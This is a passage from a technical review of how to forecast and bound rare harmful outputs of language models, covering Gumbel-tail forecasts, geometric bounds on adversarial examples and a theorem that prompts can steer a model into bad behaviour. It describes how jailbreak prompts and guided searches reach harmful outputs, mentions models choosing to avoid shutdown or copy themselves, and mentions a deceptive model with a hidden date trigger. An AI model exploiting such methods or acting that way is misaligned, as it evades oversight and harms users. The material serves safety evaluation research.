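An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. If the 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten come from the same set as the average error of 1.7, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests reduced the average error, which was between 1.2 and 1.5 with 1,000 test inputs, depending on the size of the deployment.

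The normal distribution also belongs to the Gumbel family, so knowing the family is not enough to make a good forecast. The log-normal method fits its curve mainly to ordinary inputs, while the Gumbel-tail method uses only the highest scores.

The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. Jones and colleagues say an unbiased method would do so half the time, but even a perfect value of Q would be too low in about 63% of deployments. By that standard, the Gumbel-tail forecasts are too high, which is a better error for a safety test than being too low. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the overestimates to the usual estimates of S, which on average make the highest test scores look slightly less rare than they are, so the extended line tends to climb too fast.

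In the experiments on misaligned choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The inputs differed in their system prompts. The researchers generated about 100,000 of these, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. When no test input had reached a probability of 0.5, the average errors were 0.14 and 0.18, so the advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would most need a forecast. The two methods forecast averages over sets of ten questions about equally well.

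A smaller experiment measured harm more directly. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 if fewer than ten queries had produced any answer with the key word. They used the share of answers containing that word as p(x). Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had a mean log₁₀ error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest value in deployment would be the same as in the test. In cases where the highest p(x) was below 0.5 in the test and above it in deployment, the forecast was above 0.5 three times out of four, though this figure doesn't account for false alarms.

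Each of these deployments was at most about a thousand times as large as its test, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their deployments were small enough to serve as tests themselves. They argue that reaching billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six factors of ten, and the forecast error caused by a small error in the slope grows with each one.

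### Forecasts for reworded requests

Angell and colleagues also made a forecast from the 7,725 queries in their rewording experiment. They split these queries at random and used the estimates of p(x) for 30% of them to predict the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with p(x) at or below τ, the predicted chance that at least one of n new queries is above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 5 of about 2,318 test queries had p(x) above 0.5, the predicted chance of drawing at least one such query in 1,000 would be 88%. The researchers report that such predictions were reliable at various thresholds.

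Although they introduce the calculation with extreme value theory, it uses only the measured distribution and doesn't extend the tail. If no test query is above 0.5, the predicted chance of meeting one that is will be zero for any number of new queries. But by the reasoning behind the rule of three, as many as 0.13% of queries could still be above 0.5, which would give a 73% chance of meeting at least one of them in 1,000 draws.

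The random split also made the task easier. Nearly every request had some of its rewordings in the test and others among the queries to be predicted, so the experiment shows that measured rates carry over to new wordings of familiar requests, but it is weaker evidence about new requests. Its main contribution to forecasting is a more efficient way to estimate p(x) for real harmful answers, which could replace the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used.

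### How much can ten points show?

The Gumbel-tail method uses only ten of its measurements, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it sensitive to the particular test set. Even if the scores follow the line exactly, an ideal estimate of its slope from ten points has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the worked example, moving the slope by one standard error while keeping the top 1% fixed changes the forecast for a million queries from 0.065 to about 0.01 or 0.2, depending on the direction. Averaging forecasts from many test sets roughly halved the log error for the share of harmful inputs, but a developer with that much data could instead run one larger test.

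The assumption that ξ = 0 matters even more. Extreme value theory gives a more general formula for the score that one input in n exceeds:

Q(n) = u + (σ/ξ) · [(n/n₀)^ξ − 1],

where u is the score that one input in n₀ exceeds and σ sets the scale. When ξ = 0, this becomes the straight line. The next table applies the formula to the same two measurements, at 100 and 1,000 queries, using three different values of ξ.

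| Queries n | p if ξ = −0.3 | p if ξ = 0 | p if ξ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.97 |

With ξ = −0.3, p never rises above about 0.002, however many queries users send. With ξ = 0.3, a deployment of a million queries probably includes an input that produces harmful output almost every time. Ten points are too few to distinguish these cases, because the standard error of an estimate of ξ near zero is roughly 1/√10, or 0.32.

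*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that such estimates can easily mislead. The study tested whether models with similar toxicity, both on average and in their worst tenth of answers, could still differ in the tail-shape parameter ξ. Four open-weight models each continued 30,000 prompts, and a classifier scored the continuations. Zhou set most of the criteria before the main runs, and applying them revealed three false positives.

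In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. The estimate used only the 100 highest scores, and a standard test found no problem with the fitted curve. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009.

Another false positive came from the classifier's upper limit of 1. Scores for very toxic answers piled up just below it, which pushed most of the estimates to between 0.9 and 1.2, values that indicate a heavy tail. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the estimates for the top 1% fell to between −0.18 and 0. The last false positive was a difference between two models that appeared when the tail was defined as the top 3% of scores but disappeared at nearby cut-offs.

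Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of Δξ between two models whose tail indices are near zero takes at least 15.7/(Δξ)² tail values from each. A difference of 0.1 therefore requires at least 1,570 values per model, or about 31,000 prompts if the tail is the top 5%. The formula suggests that ten values per model would reveal only differences of about 1.25 or more.

These results do not refute the Gumbel-tail method. Zhou compared models and tested no forecasts. Jones and colleagues set ξ to zero instead of estimating it, which avoids most of the noise that Zhou describes, and their double logarithm removes the upper limit at 1. Zhou's corrected estimates are near zero, which gives some support to a Gumbel-type tail, though for a different kind of score. But fixing ξ makes the forecast wrong if the real tail curves, and ten tail values are too few to reveal that curvature reliably.

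### Inputs unlike those in the test

Jones and colleagues did not study changes in D. They suggest drawing test inputs from past usage or a small trial release, but note that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it. They also propose continuing to measure p(x) after release so that the developer can update the line as new kinds of query arrive.

The researchers' work on automated attacks shows that the source of the queries matters. They forecast whether a tester with a fixed budget would find a more dangerous query by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a few or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku write many. The two models' queries had risk distributions with different tails against the same target. Across 223 settings, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the true risks differed by more than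 a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

A forecast can fail even when D stays the same, if D mixes many common inputs with a few of a more dangerous kind. Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on toxic prompts from WildChat, measuring the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment of only 2,050 prompts.

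In the main results of Jones and colleagues, by contrast, the forecasts were more often too high. A likely reason for the difference is that one model wrote all the queries about each substance in the main results, following the same instructions, while WildChat contains messages from many users. The WildChat result is probably the more relevant warning for a developer, though an offensive first word is a much narrower failure than a harmful answer.

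Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict the worst input in a large deployment from a small test if the model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones. They propose changing the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast's error, and adjust the model to reduce it. They allow only changes that would lower the risk scores, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous.

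In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version typically reduced it about threefold. The training can directly correct the forecast only for kinds of input that occur in the large training set, so a failure absent from that set may remain just as hard to predict.

An isolated failure is the extreme case. Suppose the model in the worked example also fails every time on a class of inputs that makes up one in 100,000 of D. The test will almost certainly miss the class, so the forecast for 100,000 queries is still 0.017. But a deployment of that size has a 63% chance of including an input with p(x) = 1. The ten highest scores show no sign of this failure because it has a separate cause. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model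 that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If D contains no inputs from 2032, even a perfect estimate of the tail doesn't cover that failure.

### An earlier attempt with image classifiers

Researchers met a similar problem when they used extreme value theory to measure how easily small changes to an image could fool a classifier. The CLEVER score, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates the smallest change that could alter the classifier's answer. For example, if the top label leads by 2 points, and no small change to the image can reduce that lead by more than 4 points per unit of distance, an attacker must move the image by at least 0.5 to change the answer. The maximum rate at which the lead can fall is hard to compute, so CLEVER samples slopes at random points near the image and uses the theory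 to estimate the maximum from the largest ones.

The same year, Ian Goodfellow objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that an estimate of a lower bound is not itself a lower bound. A classifier's output can be flat at almost every sampled point and still jump sharply between them. The sampled slopes are then close to zero, so CLEVER gives the classifier a high robustness score even though a small change would fool it. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) derived a new guarantee for classifiers with smoothly varying slopes, but still used extreme value theory to estimate the quantities in the bound.

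## Does a small average make harmful inputs hard to find?

A small average makes harmful inputs hard to find for someone who draws inputs at random from D. It offers much less protection against someone who can tell whether a change to an input brings it closer to failure.

### Blind search

If harmful inputs make up a share q of D, a searcher who draws inputs at random needs 1/q draws on average to find one, and has a 95% chance of finding one within about 3/q draws. Because q is at most μ/τ, the average number of draws needed is at least τ/μ. With μ = 0.000001 and τ = 0.5, that is at least 500,000 draws.

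The number of draws needed can be far above this minimum. The heavy-tailed and light-tailed models compared earlier both have an average rate of about 0.0002, so each gives its first harmful answer after about 5,000 fresh queries. But finding an input with p(x) ≥ 0.5 takes about 7,000 draws for the heavy-tailed model and 25 million for the light-tailed one.

Using a model at large scale amounts to a blind search for harmful inputs, even if no one intends it. If q is one in 100 million, a person who sends 1,000 random queries a day would need about 270 years to find a harmful input. A service that answers a billion such queries a day would receive about ten harmful inputs daily.

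If failing inputs are scattered at random, no strategy does better than blind search, for the same reason that no choice of test inputs can improve on the rule of three. A faster search has to use some pattern in where the failures occur.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

Researchers studied such patterns in image classifiers several years before they studied them in chatbots. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, so each image is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the distance between two points measures how much the images differ. Each small colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set, consists of 3,072 numbers.

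Take one image and add random noise to it, drawing a separate value for each number from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let E be the set of images that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ be the probability that a noisy image falls in E. This μ is an average failure rate in the usual sense, with D consisting of noisy copies of one image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a limit on how far a typical noisy image can be from an error. If μ is below one half,

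median distance to the nearest error ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The inequality holds for every classifier, and it becomes an equality when E is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Any other set with the same probability is at least as close to the typical noisy image.

| Error probability μ | Average random draws to find an error | Limit on the median distance |
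|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 3.1σ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 4.8σ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 6.0σ |

If errors become a million times rarer, a blind search takes a million times longer, but this distance less than doubles. The distances are also small compared with the typical length of the noise, which in 3,072 dimensions is σ√3072, or about 55σ.

When the boundary is flat, an error can be close to an image and still be very unlikely under random noise, because the noise causes an error only if it moves the image far enough straight toward the boundary. The noise moves the image by about σ in each of 3,072 directions, which adds up to a large distance, but it rarely moves the image 4.8σ in any one direction chosen in advance.

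The short distance to an error helps a searcher only if they have some information about its direction. A random step of length 4.8σ would typically move the image only about 0.09σ towards the boundary, so trying random small changes is even less effective than drawing ordinary noise.

The inequality also does not apply to the original image, before noise is added. Suppose a classifier fails exactly when the noise is longer than about 57.6σ, which happens about once in 1,000 draws. The original image is then about 57.6σ from the nearest error, while a typical noisy image is about 2.2σ from one.

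### Tests on spheres and images

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on an artificial task whose geometry they knew exactly. They trained a neural network on 50 million points to classify whether a point lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3, both in 500 dimensions. The network then made no errors on 20 million random test points, so by the rule of three, its error rate was below 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence.

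A search that used the network's internal calculations nevertheless found errors on the spheres themselves. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit for any classifier on this task, which is approximately

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

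where n is the number of dimensions. For an error rate of one in 10 million and n = 500, the limit is about 0.23. They then trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Wherever random sampling could measure the error rate, the distance was close to the maximum that the theorem allows.

Errors can be much easier to find for someone who understands the model, as another of their networks shows. It multiplies the squares of 500 coordinates by learned coefficients, adds the results and checks whether the total exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between about 0.59 and 1. After the researchers trained it on a million points, 325 coefficients were outside this range, yet the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. A random point's length is spread over all the coordinates, so the errors in the coefficients average out, but the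 result for a point along a single axis depends on only one coefficient. Random sampling would need about 10²⁰ draws to find a misclassified point, while anyone who can read the coefficients can find one immediately by choosing an axis whose coefficient is out of range.

The researchers also continued training this network from a state with no errors. Its average loss (the quantity that training reduces) fell, but its loss on the worst points rose, and after 1,000 steps the search found errors again. Improving an average can therefore create new failures.

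These errors were avoidable, since the same design learned to classify every point correctly when given unlimited training data. With the original design, the search found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions, although the researchers note that this does not prove there were none.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, moved from spheres to real images. If a classifier has a flat boundary and gets 1% of noisy images wrong at σ = 0.1, its nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. Typical noise at that level in CIFAR-10 has a length of 5.54, about 24 times that distance. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and then searched for the nearest error to each original image. Most of the distances were close to the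 prediction for a flat boundary.

To compare the classifiers directly with the isoperimetric inequality, they drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for an error near every copy. All five classifiers were already close to the limit it sets. Errors were further from the inputs of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, but mainly because it made fewer errors in noise.

Ford and colleagues also suggest using random noise to check whether a defence works. Several published defences seemed to move errors further from the original inputs but only made the search for errors fail. None of them reduced the error rate on noisy inputs. A search can therefore miss errors because it was poor, and the average failure rate can sometimes be used to detect this.

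A classifier of handwritten digits was an exception because it became more resistant to small changes without making fewer errors on noisy images. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its decision boundary, which was not close to flat. The result does not contradict the inequality, which covers noisy images but not the originals.

### From images to text

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, proved a version for strings of n bits, with every string equally likely. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, then for large n at least half of all strings are within about 1.17√n bit changes of an error, and 99% are within about 2.34√n. For strings of 10,000 bits, these distances are 117 and 234 bits, while two random strings differ in about 5,000 bits. By the same calculation, lowering the error rate to one in a million raises the distance for half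 of all strings only to about 240 bits.

A similar limit applies to prompts of n tokens if D draws every token independently, as Wu and Hilton's did, and the model always or never fails on each prompt. Let m be the average number of tokens that someone would have to replace to turn a random prompt into a failing one. Replacing one token changes this number by at most 1, so a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality limits the chance that it is 0. That chance is μ, so

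μ ≤ e^(−2m²/n), and therefore m ≤ √(n · log(1/μ)/2).

With μ = 0.000001, the limit is about 83 tokens for a 1,000-token prompt and about 12 for a 20-token prompt. The result is informative for long prompts but much less so for short ones, because replacing 12 of 20 tokens changes most of the prompt.

The more serious obstacle is that people do not choose tokens independently when they write. The argument needs a distribution in which the neighbourhood of any set with positive probability quickly grows to include almost everything. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) calls this the isoperimetry assumption and describes how, in high dimensions, the share outside the neighbourhood shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance. Real queries might violate this assumption. If a chatbot fails only on prompts in a rare language, a typical English prompt must change almost completely to cause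 a failure, even though μ is above zero. Diochnos and colleagues say that their result does not cover images, voices or other data of practical interest.

The definition of an error on a changed input also matters. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish three definitions, which compare the classifier's answer on the changed input with (1) its answer on the original input, (2) the correct answer to the original input, or (3) the correct answer to the changed input. A judge who labels the model's reply to the prompt it actually received uses the third. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives limits using the second. Under that definition, nearby errors can exist even if the classifier makes no mistakes on ordinary inputs. If examples of two classes are close enough together, some point between them is a small change away from both, and any label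 the classifier gives that point will be wrong for at least one of them. A chatbot that refused every request would avoid harmful answers even at such a point, so this result does not prove that a chatbot has harmful inputs.

The sphere and image experiments are therefore useful history, but they do not measure how close failures are to a chatbot's ordinary prompts. The most relevant evidence for language models is the rewording experiment described earlier.

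### A theorem about language models

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoid distances between prompts altogether. They treat the text that a model would write without a prompt as a mixture of two sources,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is badly behaved, P₊ is well behaved, and α is the weight of the bad component. A score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) measures the behaviour of each sentence. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

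- After every possible prompt, the average score of the next sentence from P₋ is at most some negative number γ.
- After any number of sentences written by P₋, the two components still differ in what they would write next. On average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, is greater than a fixed number β.

Then for any ε > 0, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and a prompt of this length is enough:

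(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences.

The theorem follows from Bayes' rule. A prompt s changes the odds that the model continues like P₋ instead of P₊ from α/(1 − α) to

[α/(1 − α)] · [P₋(s)/P₊(s)].

If s is typical of P₋, the logarithm of the last ratio grows by more than β per sentence on average. The odds therefore grow exponentially with prompt length, and the length needed to overcome a small α grows only with log(1/α). For ε = 0.01, the formula gives the following lengths.

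| Weight α | Sentences if β = 5 | Sentences if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.6 | 129 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 | 198 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 | 267 |

As with the isoperimetric inequality, making failures a million times rarer only roughly doubles the limit on prompt length. The formula gives an upper limit, so shorter prompts may also work.

Some common protections increase the required prompt length without removing the guarantee. If the developer generates 100 replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the required length grows by log(100)/β, or about 0.9 sentences for β = 5. Under further assumptions, a fixed system prompt that encourages good behaviour adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length. In a conversation, the user also has to write more to outweigh the model's well-behaved replies.

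The weight α describes what the model writes without a prompt, while the average harmful-output rate μ depends on what users send. A low μ in deployment therefore doesn't determine α or show that the mixture the theorem requires exists.

### Does the theorem apply to trained models?

The paper's abstract refers to any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing, but the theorem requires more than this. Suppose that every sentence a model writes has a 0.01% chance of being harmful, whatever came before it. Harmful behaviour then has a positive probability, but no prompt can make it more likely.

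The theorem does not apply to this model because the model has no suitable component P₋. A component with weight α can assign a text at most 1/α times the probability the whole model assigns it. The probability that this model produces a text in which a large share of the sentences are harmful falls exponentially with the text's length, so no component with a fixed weight could keep producing such texts as they get longer.

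Wolf and colleagues defend the mixture by noting that a language model learns from many sources of text, some of them toxic. One can write the model's distribution as a sum over those sources and then group them into two components. This is a good reason to expect some mixture, but not necessarily one in which the bad component stays bad after every prompt. Safety training might leave a model that occasionally writes a harmful sentence and then returns to normal. The theorem would not cover such isolated slips, because it applies only to a bad component that persists.

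The requirement that β stay above a fixed value is doubtful for a similar reason. If the two components become more alike as the text gets longer, each extra sentence changes the odds by less. Wolf and colleagues show that a weaker condition, in which the difference shrinks as a power law, still leads to a result, but the required length can then depend on α differently. A very small β may also require more text than the model can read at once.

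The researchers tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract a real model's true components, so they used the chat model itself as the well-behaved component and a copy trained to be disagreeable as the other. They estimated β at about 20 for this pair. A separate fit predicted that the model would lose its agreeable behaviour after about three sentences of suitable text, which was close to what happened. Adding a standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

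Across the behaviours and models tested, plausible values were 5 to 20 for β and 18 to 30 for log(1/α). With ε = 0.01, these values give input lengths of about 1 to 7 sentences. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but it measured traits such as agreeableness, not the release of dangerous information. The copy representing the bad component was also an approximation, so the fitted α may not be the weight of any real component.

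The same experiments raise the possibility that safety training makes harmful inputs rarer but easier to reach. The estimated β was five times as large for the chat model as for the version without this training. If training reduced α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹ but raised β from 4 to 20, the length for ε = 0.01 would fall from 3.2 sentences to 1.3. Wolf and colleagues present this effect as an open conjecture.

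The conference slides for *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* state that a sufficiently long prompt can always misalign a model with frozen weights. "Always" is too strong without the paper's assumptions. The restriction to frozen weights also leaves room for methods that alter the model's internal calculations while it runs. A separate program that blocks harmful replies changes the distribution of outputs users see, so the assumptions would have to hold for the model and the program together.

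*Mission Impossible* (2024), a later statistical account of jailbreaking, contrasts its approach with Wolf and colleagues' focus on single sentences. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the next sentence, but say the theory could use paragraphs as its units instead, with different values of α and β.

The 2024 account considers all the ways in which a model could divide its probability among n possible outputs, of which n₀ are harmful. It treats a division as safe if the harmful outputs have a total probability of at most p. If every division is equally likely, the share of unsafe ones is

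Σ C(n − 1, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n−1−j), where j runs from 0 to n₀ − 1.

With 101 possible outputs and p = 0.05, about 97% of divisions are unsafe if 10 of the outputs are harmful, and 0.6% are unsafe if only one is. The account then derives a lower limit on the chance that limited changes to a prompt can move a model into the unsafe region.

This calculation has a different weakness from Wolf and colleagues' theorem. Safety training deliberately moves a model away from the unsafe divisions, so developers are not picking one at random from all possible divisions. The volume of the unsafe region therefore matters only if we also assume that training does not push models too strongly away from that region. Neither result shows how quickly a person without special knowledge of the model would find a harmful prompt.

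### If similar inputs have similar risks

A low average would say more about individual inputs if p(x) changed slowly between similar ones. Let d(x, y) be the number of words that differ between two prompts, and suppose that changing one word never changes the elicitation probability by more than L. If x is a harmful input, with p(x) ≥ τ, then

p(y) ≥ τ − L · d(x, y) ≥ τ/2 for every y with d(x, y) ≤ τ/(2L),

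μ ≥ (τ/2) · (total probability under D of those inputs y).

For example, if L = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, every prompt within five word changes of a harmful input has an elicitation probability of at least 0.25. If those prompts make up one in 10,000 queries, μ must be at least 0.000025. A developer who knew that μ was lower could rule out a harmful input at the centre of that neighbourhood, even if nobody had sent that exact prompt. This bound is stronger than the earlier one for a single input because it uses the probability of the whole neighbourhood.

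The neighbourhood can still be too small. Of the 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely 20-token prompts discussed earlier, a fraction of about 10⁻⁷¹ are within five token changes of a given prompt. For a result to be useful for free text, risk would have to change slowly with meaning, so that the neighbourhood included all the ordinary ways of making the same request.

The available evidence is against strong smoothness of this kind. In the rewording experiment, Phi-4's p(x) jumped from below one in a million to 0.19, so L must be at least about 0.19 if each rewording counts as one step. One could instead assume that a rewording multiplies p(x) by at most some factor, but that factor would have to be at least 200,000. If a harmful input had p(x) = 0.5 and its rewordings made up one in 10,000 queries, the bound would guarantee only that μ was at least about 2.5 in 10 billion, which is far too low for a test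 to detect.

Risk may change slowly in some respects and sharply in others, as it did for the template questions in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. Under greedy decoding, changing a single word can move p(x) from 0 to 1, and the designer of a planted trigger wants such a jump. Smoothness may also require a larger model. *The Price of Robustness* argues that stable classifiers need more parameters than they would need just to fit their training data.

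Where smoothness does hold, it affects blind and guided searches differently. Suppose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with scale σ, and p(x) changes by at most L per unit of distance. A standard inequality, which combines smoothness with isoperimetry, then gives

P(p(x) ≥ μ + t) ≤ e^(−t²/(2L²σ²)).

If Lσ = 0.1 and μ = 0.0001, fewer than 4 inputs in a million have p(x) ≥ 0.5, compared with the 200 in a million that Markov's inequality allows. A blind search would need at least 250,000 draws on average to find one. But each harmful input would have neighbours with a raised risk, so a searcher who can measure p(x) could follow the rising risk towards it. An isolated failure has no such neighbours, so a searcher without inside knowledge of the model might have no better method than blind search.
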